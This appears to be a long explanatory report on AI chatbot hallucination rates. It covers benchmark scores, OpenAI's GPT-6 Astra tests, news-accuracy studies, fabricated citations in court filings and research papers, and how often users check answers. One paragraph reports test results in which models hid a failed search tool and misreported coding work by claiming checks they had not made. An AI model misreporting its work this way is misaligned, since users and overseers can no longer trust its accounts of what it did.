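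Carbon answers about 58.6% of questions correctly and about 4.6% incorrectly. These figures come from its net score of 54, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Wrong answers make up 11% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, so if x is its accuracy in per cent, x − 0.11 × (100 − x) = 54. This gives an x of about 58.6, and 11% of the remaining 41.4% is about 4.6%.

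| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 10 | 37 |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |

(Carbon's first three figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

Fable was right about two times in three, though its "hallucination rate" of 69% could easily be read as meaning it was wrong that often. Not counting partially correct and unattempted answers, about 24% of Fable's answers were wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's.

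A model's hallucination rate can go up when the model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Of the 50 questions it doesn't get right, it answers 10 wrongly, so its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. Its developer then teaches it the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on. The new version gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10, so its rate is 10/20, or 50%. Users would see the same number of wrong answers as before and 30 more right ones.

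A very low hallucination rate can also come with modest knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the test, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three and so no higher than 46. By the same algebra as for Carbon, Argon answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and gave between 2 and 4 wrong answers per 100 questions.

The hallucination rate still helps show what a model does when it doesn't know an answer. Fable had instructions to abstain when unsure, but it still gave false answers to most of the questions it didn't get right. That fits the argument that training rewards guessing. Carbon abstained far more often than Fable but gave about nine fewer correct answers per 100 questions.

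Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, Fable scores 68 − 22L and Carbon about 58.6 − 4.6L. The two are equal when L is about 0.54. When the penalty is smaller, for instance in brainstorming, Fable's extra correct answers outweigh its extra errors. With a penalty of 3 points, Fable scores 2, barely more than the 0 a model would get by refusing every question, while Carbon scores about 45.

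These scores are much higher than those of a year earlier. In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a model that never answered would get. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. The rise from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the progress, since the newer questions are harder. Altman predicted this kind of improvement, though it came after his deadline of mid-2025.

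The November figures predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. They also provide little evidence about easy questions, because the test keeps only questions that require an expert to answer. Jackson and colleagues warn that their comparisons may not hold for questions of a different difficulty.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tests its models on questions closer to ordinary use, drawn from ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from such conversations with earlier models, after the company had removed identifying details. The test measures whether the new answer contains any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged.

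GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did substantially better on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was largest at the settings where the models answer fastest and reason least, which is good for people who want a quick reply and never change the settings.

OpenAI expects these error rates to be much higher than the true rates in its products, because it chose conversations that were especially likely to produce hallucinations. That choice could also bias the comparison between Sol and Astra. If Sol was among the models whose users flagged errors, the test includes questions chosen because Sol had failed them, but none chosen because Astra had. Users can also flag only the errors they notice, so the test is unlikely to include plausible mistakes about subjects unfamiliar to them.

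The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that Astra's "hallucination rate also fell from 12.2% to 4.2%", but these figures probably cover only false claims that a model makes about its own abilities and tools. They come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, where a table of alignment results lists them as scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The same announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which counts false claims of this kind. Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make them, which roughly matches the drop from 12.2% to 4.2%.

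Since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is 2.9, these are very likely the same test. A model would fail it by claiming, for example, that it can read a user's calendar when it has no access to one. Such hallucinations can waste users' time, but if the tests are the same, the 4.2% doesn't show how often Astra gets a date or a drug dose wrong. Either way, the figure is the result of one internal benchmark, not the share of ChatGPT answers that contain a false statement.

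In another test, OpenAI gave each model a task that would normally need a web search, but with a search tool that didn't work. It counted how often the model's final message didn't mention the problem. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. In a coding test designed to tempt models into misreporting their work, including by claiming checks they hadn't made, Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra.

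Ratios like these are hard to interpret without the rates behind them. A tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5%, which would leave a serious problem, or from 1% to 0.1%, which would leave hardly any. OpenAI also ran these tests without the instructions it gives models in its products to discourage such behaviour, so ChatGPT should do better than the models tested. But the failure is a bad one when it happens, because someone who thinks a model has looked up the answer has less reason to check it.

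### News questions with search on

A much higher figure, 45%, is still cited for everyday questions. It comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) with the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions that had come from audiences. They rated 2,709 answers, and 45% had at least one "significant issue", which the EBU defines as something that could materially mislead the user.

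That figure covers much more than false statements, because the journalists also rated qualities such as sourcing and context. The closest thing to a hallucination rate is the 20% of answers with a significant accuracy problem, a category that includes misquotation. The most common serious problem was sourcing, in 31% of answers. Some cited pages that didn't support their claims, and others gave no source at all. The journalists also found that 14% of answers lacked important context.

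When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer had several of these problems. Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as fact, altered one of the quotations, and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for every other assistant, so it accounts for a good part of the 45%.

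Results also varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants had trouble with changing death tolls and with stories involving many actors. Some of the questions with the worst results, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, are partly matters of judgement, so a poor rating doesn't necessarily mean the answer contained a false statement.

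The study may make the assistants look somewhat worse than they would to a typical user. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few people ask for news that way, and the request gave the assistants an extra chance to cite something badly. The raters also worked for publishers, and the report includes a complaint that AI assistants draw readers away from publishers' sites. But the raters knew the stories and could catch errors that most readers would miss, and testing the free versions was sensible because most people use them.

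The assistants had already improved by the time the study came out. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its own first round to 37% in the second. Refusals fell from 3% to 0.5% across the whole second study, so the assistants were attempting nearly every question. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure in July 2026. By then the figure described products more than a year old, because the broadcasters had collected the answers in May and June 2025.

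Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a newer and better test of search. In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about news that the BBC had published the same day. The questions asked for specifics such as an exact figure or a named source. Because the stories were only hours old, the models had to find the answers rather than recall them from training. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% right, followed by Grok 4 with 95.0%.

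These results are impressive, but people who ask a chatbot about the news don't supply a list of possible answers. When the researchers had the chatbots answer freely, accuracy dropped by 16–17 percentage points. A system at 95% would fall to just under 80%. The ranking of the systems stayed the same.

Most of the mistakes came from search. Of 1,497 wrong answers, 39% arose because the system failed to find relevant material, and another 33% because it found a page on the same subject with different facts and used that. For example, one question was what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot found an English industry site that put the share at 10–12%, and answered 10%. When a system found the right article, it almost always took the right answer from it.

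Examples like this are hard to classify as errors, because the chatbot didn't invent its figure and the BBC's may not be the better one. But a user who wanted the contents of that day's story got something else, with little or no sign of the switch. This happened most in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, against 89–91% for the other five regional services. The systems could read Hindi well, but their search tools often returned English pages.

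Two features of the study put some companies at a disadvantage. The BBC restricts AI firms' access to its site, so chatbots that comply have to find the story elsewhere. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made the searches favour English pages.

### Questions that contain a mistake

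People often get a name wrong or merge two events when they ask a question. Suzgun and Zou imitated this by changing one detail in each of a set of questions about American and Canadian news. The four leading models they tested this way had scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions, but Grok 4 scored 70% on the altered ones and GPT-5 scored 19%.

Models that were better at spotting false details in a question were not always better at answering it correctly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. Grok 4 flagged 59% but did best overall because its searches often found the correct facts anyway. A flag may be nearly as useful to a user as the right answer, since it shows that something in the question needs checking.

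NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has tested how chatbots respond to false claims that spread online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* found that the share of questions chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated the false claim almost doubled, to 35%. NewsGuard blames the arrival of web search, which let chatbots answer questions about current events but also exposed them to propaganda sites.

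By August 2026 the results were better. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught the false premise.

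The 2025 and 2026 tests used different questions, so the difference between them isn't a measured improvement. The change of models may explain some of the contrast with GPT-5's 19%, and so may the kind of falsehood tested. Famous falsehoods have usually been contradicted in reporting that a search can find, but nobody publishes a correction of one user's mistaken memory. A chatbot might therefore be trustworthy on well-known hoaxes and still accept a wrong date in an ordinary question.

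In the same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models answered with misinformation when it asked chatbots about fake content and false claims in circulation. This happened even when the charity had already published an article correcting the claim.

Findings like these are good evidence that chatbots still pass on false claims, but no evidence of how often they do. An error rate depends on how many questions were asked, so fifty errors would be dreadful in a hundred questions but very good in ten thousand. Full Fact also chose subjects on which people were already spreading false information, much as deBoer chose requests that he knew would cause trouble.

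The charity Full Fact ran a more systematic benchmark. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions.

The faults were subtler than invented facts and easier to act on by mistake. Some chatbots gave outdated figures or policies as if they were current. Several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones, so an answer could be right for a user in London and wrong for one in Glasgow. Answers to the same question could also vary over time, so a single test can make a chatbot look better or worse than it is.

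### Whether the wording gives a warning

Errors would do less damage if models sounded unsure when they were wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They put 142 factual questions to five models with published weights, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and looked for phrases such as "I think" or "might" in the answers rather than asking the models to rate their own confidence.

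About 75% of the wrong answers contained no such hedge. Hedges were still more common in wrong answers (25%) than in right ones (11%). Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time, so a hedge is a useful warning, but a confident tone is poor reassurance. A reader shown one right and one wrong answer, each chosen at random, who distrusted the less confident one and guessed at random when they sounded equally sure, would identify the wrong answer only 56% of the time.

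The researchers also asked each question with its main subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A sensible reply is to ask which chief. The models asked for the missing information or declined in about a third of cases and answered the rest. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39% to 52%, and the wrong answers contained hedges about as often as before. The models mentioned the missing context or stated whom they assumed the question was about in only 27 of 471 answers.

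These error rates are far too high to apply to the best commercial models. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level available, and told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. Fourteen of the questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw. The definition of a hedge was also so narrow that an answer containing "likely" counted as unhedged, so the 75% includes some answers with a mild warning. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to over 82% for Nemotron 3 Super.

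Even so, most of the errors these models made would still count as hallucinations if the term covered only confident errors, as Yona and colleagues propose.

### The rate nobody has measured well

The error rate in ordinary use with search on would do most to settle the argument, but none of these tests measures it. AA-Omniscience forbids search and uses deliberately difficult questions, while OpenAI's factuality test is built from known failures. The news studies allow search but cover only one subject, and an awkward one, because the facts change by the hour and publishers block some of the search tools.

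A good estimate would start with a random sample of real conversations. The model would search, or fail to search, as it does for users, and people would check its answers against outside evidence. This would also meet deBoer's objection to benchmarks, because it would measure the accumulated experience he trusts more, without relying on the people who happen to complain.

Checking the answers takes the most work in measuring error rates. AA-Omniscience can grade thousands of answers with little effort because each question has one short correct answer. A reply to a real user's question about a boiler may run to several paragraphs, some of which depend on the make of the boiler, and checking it may take an hour and some expertise.

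The researchers would also have to choose what to count. Suppose an answer makes 20 factual claims, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of such answers contain at least one error. A company could truthfully report either that 1% of its model's claims are false or that 18% of its answers contain a false claim. OpenAI's test on flagged conversations uses the stricter method of counting answers with any error, but this gives a wrong middle initial the same weight as a wrong dose.

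Developers are best placed to measure how often chatbots give users false answers, because they hold the conversations. OpenAI already grades the conversations that users flag, and could grade a random sample the same way. A single average would still hide differences between types of request. Many people ask chatbots to polish an email or suggest a name for a cat, where there is little to get wrong, and enough such requests would make the overall error rate look low even if answers about medicines were often false.

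## Invented references and quotations

Asking chatbots for quotations and citations, as deBoer did, is still risky if the model answers from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models without web search in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* and found that those released in 2026 invented a paper in about 35% of their responses. Web search prevents most invented sources, but it is much less effective at preventing citations of real sources that don't support what the model wrote. Both kinds of error have reached courts, journals and newspapers.

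### Why references are hard

A reference gives exact details in a predictable form: names, a title, a journal or court, a year and often a page number. Models were trained on millions of references and reproduce the form easily. The details are like the birthdays in Kalai's theory, because you can't work out a paper's third author or first page number from its subject. A model that lacks these details can fill in plausible ones, and the result looks just like a real reference.

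False references often contain true parts, which makes them more convincing. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Walters and Wilder checked citations written by early versions of ChatGPT and found many that combined real authors and journals with invented titles. Links were more common in the fabricated citations (18%) than in the genuine ones (5%), according to the summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

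A citation's source must exist as described and support the claim. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a real source that does not support the claim. An answer cited the paper on the SimpleQA benchmark for the statement that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the designers of SimpleQA required answers that do not change over time.

Search helps models cite real sources more than it helps them cite sources that support their claims, because a results page shows the title and usually the authors, and the model only has to copy them. To make sure that a source supports a claim, the model has to open it, find the right passage, which may be deep inside a PDF or behind a paywall, and write nothing that goes beyond it. Even without search, models are better at citing real sources than at citing ones that support the claim. Fan and colleagues suggest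 that this is because titles are repeated across the web, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text.

### References written from memory

Early models often invented references. Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. In November 2025, Linardon and colleagues published a similar test of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model from 2024, on mental health topics. The model fabricated 6% of its citations on major depressive disorder, but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Kalai's theory would predict this difference, since the training data contains much less about the less familiar conditions.

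The September 2026 test by Topaz and colleagues covers newer models. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it in full, with an identifier such as a DOI. A program searched four indexes, including PubMed and Google Scholar, for each title the models gave, and the researchers reviewed possible matches by hand. They called a reference fabricated if no indexed paper had its title.

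Across all 26 models, 55% of the responses were fabricated. That average includes some very small models and some from 2023, so the results for the five models released in 2026 are more useful. Those five fabricated 35% of their responses and got every detail right in 32%. In most of the rest, they cited a real paper with a wrong detail or refused to supply a reference.

The usual wrong detail was the list of authors. Among references to a real paper with a working identifier, 97% had the right journal and 96% the right year, but only 52% had the right authors. Typically the model gave the first author correctly and made up the others. Models that were equally good at naming a real paper differed greatly in how well they described it:

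| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors right, among those | Every detail right, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 68% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 29% | 20% |

An invented co-author is a much smaller error than an invented paper, because the reader can still find the work. But it is a false statement about real people, and it makes a genuine reference look suspicious to anyone who checks it.

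Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10%, but it declined to give a reference in 52% of its responses. Of the responses that did give one, 21% were fabricated. Only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined more than 3% of the time. The same tradeoff between errors and useful answers appeared on AA-Omniscience. Here abstention looks like the better choice, because a researcher who gets no reference can still search for one but may publish a false one.

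These figures are probably not typical of everyday requests. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was one that Topaz's group had already identified as fabricated in the published paper. The models seldom repeated the fabricated reference and usually made up a different one, but real references for these passages may still be unusually hard to find. The newest model in the test dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6 or the Claude Fable models. The researchers also didn't check whether the real papers supported the passages, so a reference with every detail right could still have failed to support its passage.

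A lower fabrication rate doesn't always mean that users see fewer false references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares older and newer open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families, all without internet access. The newer models cited far more works, so the number of invented references per answer rose in all four pairs of models, and several-fold in three of them, even where the share of false citations did not rise. The suggested explanation is that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find. When the tool is missing, the models keep citing and make up references they would otherwise have looked up. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the same model can cite well in one product and badly in another.

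### HalluHard: what search fixes

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, tests both existence and support, with and without search. It has 950 opening questions in four fields:

- 250 on law, most of them from an earlier study of legal research tools and the rest modelled on Californian bar exams
- 250 on research, based on papers from 2023 or earlier, half of them little cited and half with more than 1,000 citations
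- 250 on medical guidelines, such as those of the British body NICE
- 200 on programming in Python, R, Scala and Elixir

Each question starts a conversation with three answers. A second model plays the user and writes a natural follow-up question after each of the first two. Except in programming, the prompts require a citation for each factual claim.

To grade the answers, another model picks out individual claims with their citations and searches the web for each cited source. It reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't fully support the claim. Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three fields with citations. They took up to five claims from each answer, with at most 1,500 claims per field for each model. In programming, they graded whole answers and failed any that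 installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist.

Two postgraduate students checked the grader on more than 120 claims about research papers. Its verdicts matched their joint verdicts 97% of the time on whether the reference was right and 88% on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on support 92.5% of the time, so the grader was a little less reliable than a person. The checking took them about ten hours, which helps explain why few readers check claims themselves.

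Without search, GPT-5.2 Thinking had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 54%, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 60%. These averages count individual claims in three fields and whole answers in programming. With search, Opus's rate fell to 30% and GPT-5.2 Thinking's to 38%. Fan and colleagues tested only these two models with search, because the open models had no built-in search and the grader couldn't open Gemini's links.

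Search did not help everywhere. It cut Opus's rate on medical guidelines from 86% to 29%, but GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate on law went from 34% to 36%, and Opus's on programming rose from 26% to 29%. More reasoning did not reliably help either. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 did much better with some reasoning than with none, but worse at the medium setting than at the low setting. Opus's results barely changed between settings.

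The results on research questions show which errors search fixed. Fan and colleagues report how often the reference itself was wrong and how often a claim failed for any reason. The second rate minus the first is the share of claims that cited a correct reference but went beyond what it supports.

| Per 100 claims on research questions | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
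|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference invented or wrongly described | 28 | 6 | 39 | 7 |
| Reference correct, claim not fully supported | 47 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Reference correct, claim supported | 25 | 47 | 16 | 70 |

(One column adds up to 99 because of rounding.)

Search removed about four fifths of the bad references from both models. It also halved the unsupported citations for Opus, but left them almost unchanged for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With search, 52 of every 100 GPT claims were faulty, and a user who confirmed that every source existed would have caught 6 of them. Fan and colleagues trace part of the difference between the models to the kinds of source they cited. GPT more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open, while Opus more often cited encyclopedic pages that it could read. This made Opus's claims easier to match to their sources, but those sources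 weren't necessarily the ones a researcher would want.

A hallucination rate of 30% here means that the grader failed 30% of the claims, not that 30% were false. The grader failed claims that the source supported only in part or whose reference had the wrong year, and some of those must have been true. The questions were also deliberately obscure. On LongFact, an older test with long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models had error rates of around 1% without search, while GPT-5 Thinking averaged 65% on HalluHard. People who ask about famous subjects get error rates closer to the lower figure, and lawyers or researchers who want a citation for every sentence get rates closer to the higher one.

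In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates also rose as the conversation went on, apparently because the models relied on their own earlier mistakes. In programming the rates fell, since the follow-up questions were usually narrower. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers about research came up again later, from 16 of 433 for DeepSeek Reasoner to 34 of 166 for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. A repeated reference may look confirmed when the model is only repeating its own earlier answer.

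In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about works that don't exist and some about obscure real ones. The models abstained more often on the invented works than on the obscure ones, where they were more likely to guess. They may be able to detect when a title is entirely unfamiliar, while a little-known paper appears in their training data just often enough to prompt a guess. A user who tests a chatbot by asking about a made-up paper could therefore trust it too much.

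### Court filings

On 13 November 2026 the president of the European Court of Human Rights approved a two-year ban on a Romanian lawyer representing applicants. According to Irish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*, the judges found that her AI-drafted submissions cited cases that don't exist and made-up paragraphs attributed to genuine judgments. They also found that the submissions described real case law inaccurately or cited rulings that contradicted her argument. The lawyer acknowledged using AI and called the mistakes "inaccuracies" and "citation errors". She admitted that she hadn't checked all the citations sufficiently, but the court found that she hadn't checked some at all, although its judgments are in an online database. The judges had spent considerable time on verification and on proceedings about her conduct.

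Citing a real judgment for a paragraph it doesn't contain is the legal equivalent of HalluHard's unsupported citation, and the error can remain after a correction. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing were invented, although the cases were real. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

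A model can invent material even when the user gives it the right documents. In New Mexico, a defence lawyer in a murder appeal gave ChatGPT a transcript and other case papers and asked for a summary. His brief relied on testimony that ChatGPT had invented. The state's supreme court fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt, according to *Un avocat a été sanctionné pour avoir présenté un faux témoignage*. The lawyer said he hadn't known that AI could hallucinate facts.

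Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and lecturer, has kept a database of court cases involving AI-hallucinated material since April 2025. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions for cases in which AI use was only alleged. Many entries record only a warning, so the total does not show how many lawyers were punished.

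Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Among the lawyers' entries, 116 included a professional sanction, and the median payment, where the court ordered one, was $3,000. The database also includes judges and arbitrators. A court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that don't exist.

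Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* used the database and found that the lawyers who file these briefs are mostly solo practitioners and small firms. Such lawyers often have no colleague to check a brief. But small practices also file a great many cases, so the finding doesn't show that they are more careless per filing. Large firms have filed such briefs too. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms in New York, apologised to a federal judge for a filing with fabricated citations, as the think tank AEI notes.

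Only 117 of the 587 lawyers' entries name a tool, so it is rarely possible to tell which one was at fault. About half of those 117 mention ChatGPT, but roughly 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which leading tools of this kind hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, even though they search a database of cases. The same article mentions a new state court rule under which filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", which covers whether a source exists and at least part of whether it supports the claim.

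The number of cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely credits better models and tools. He started the database to find out whether hallucinations were a problem, and has concluded that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

A count like this is the product of three numbers: how many filings people write with AI, what share of those contain a hallucination, and what share of the hallucinations a court notices and writes about. If twice as many people use AI and the models make half as many errors, the count stays the same. If judges and opponents start checking every citation, the count rises even if nothing else changes. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, stressed that the database records people who were caught. Nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed, or how many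 filings written with AI had no problems.

The steep rise up to 2025 is therefore weak evidence that models or lawyers were getting worse. The recent fall is more informative, because use and scrutiny have probably both grown in 2026, which would have raised the count. Either models are making fewer of these errors or people are catching more of them before filing, but the count doesn't show which.

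Some of the fall may also come from delays in recording cases. Subtracting the 2026 cases from Charlotin's total leaves about 944 from earlier years. On 29 December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712, so Charlotin must have added some 230 older decisions afterwards. The count for the third quarter of 2026 will probably grow too, though there had already been seven weeks to add cases when Robert reported it.

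### Published research

Researchers can measure invented references better in scholarly papers, because they can run the same check on every paper instead of waiting for someone to complain. Topaz and colleagues did this for 2.5 million biomedical papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, one in 458 did in 2025, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to The Decoder, the team flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

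Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a much larger estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, which publish papers before peer review. Some titles fail to match because of typing errors or because the work isn't indexed. The researchers treated the share of unmatched titles from before ChatGPT's release as ordinary error and counted only the excess since then as hallucination. The excess began in 2023 and grew fastest from mid-2024.

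By August 2025, hallucinated citations had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central (about one in 370), 0.39% on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and 1.91% on SSRN, which carries social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections took in 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

Both audits show a steep rise in invented references, but their figures differ widely. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz's group flagged in more than three years. Much of the gap must come from method. Topaz's group left out references without a PubMed identifier. It tested whether the references it flagged were fabricated but not how many it had missed, a limitation noted in Practical Neurology, so its figure is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues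 can't identify which individual references are false, and anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate their estimate. But they checked only titles, so their estimate leaves out references that pair a real title with invented authors.

Neither audit proves that language models caused it. Topaz's group also mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell fake research, as possible causes. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence about the cause. They found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts looked more AI-written, and in fields with more AI use. The false references were also spread thinly over many papers, which looks less like fraud than like authors accepting a model's suggestions without checking them all. Authors whose papers had false references tended to have published less before, so they may have been less able to spot a false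 one.

Each year's papers go through the same check, so closer scrutiny doesn't explain the rise in these audits. The share of false references in print rises as more authors ask models for references, and can therefore grow even while every new model is better than the last. The audits are consistent with the evidence that models have improved, but they show that by early 2026 the improvement had not yet made up for the growth in use.

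Peer review catches few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85% of the suspect references remained in the published versions. Even computer scientists make these errors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports an audit of 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology, which found hallucinated references in 0.28% of the papers from 2024 and 2.59% of those from 2025.

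Moderators at arXiv screen papers but don't routinely audit reference lists. The rate of hallucinated citations was 4.5 times as high in the papers they rejected as in the ones they accepted, but an estimated 79% of nonexistent citations still got through.

The Decoder reports that arXiv has since introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors. On 1 October 2026, the server also began to limit how many papers anyone may submit. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. The server received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost double the figure for September 2024. The limit gives moderators more time for each paper, but it doesn't detect invented references. Topaz's group wants journals to check references automatically when a paper arrives, and to screen the papers they have already published.

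Reports outside academia get no such screening. In June 2026, Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI* (2026) described hallucinations in a report on AI by the accounting firm KPMG.

### Journalism and books

In journalism, the usual error is a false quotation. The technology site Ars Technica dismissed its reporter Benj Edwards in early 2026 after publishing an article of his that attributed AI-generated quotations to a real person. The book *The Future of Truth* also contained misattributed quotations, and a New York Times reporter printed an AI summary as a politician's own words.

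A false quotation from a real person is hard for an editor to spot, because the person has usually spoken on the subject and may well hold the view in question. A model that summarises a speech or a blog post can produce a fair paraphrase, which becomes a false quotation when the model or the reporter puts quotation marks around it. To check the quotation, an editor has to find the exact words in a recording or a text. But a living person who reads the article will know at once that the quotation is false, whereas an invented paper has no author to complain. This may be why false quotations in well-known publications come to light fairly quickly.

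Sometimes the speaker is invented as well. In June 2026 Techdirt carried a complaint by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, about a site called News-USA Today. Within two months the site had quoted five EFF experts, none of whom exist. The EFF could notice because the site used its name, but if the site had made up the institute too, nobody would have been there to object. These cases show that false quotations get past reporters and editors, but not how often, because journalism has no equivalent of the audits of research papers.

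## What people believe about AI errors and how often they check

Lawyers and researchers can catch invented cases and papers by looking them up, so the harm these errors do depends partly on how often people check. In a six-country survey, a third of the people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often click the links. In a set of 9,830 conversations with Claude, users checked facts in 8.7%. The two figures measure different things, since the survey records what people remember or like to say about themselves, while the conversations don't show checks made in another browser tab.

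### What people say about accuracy

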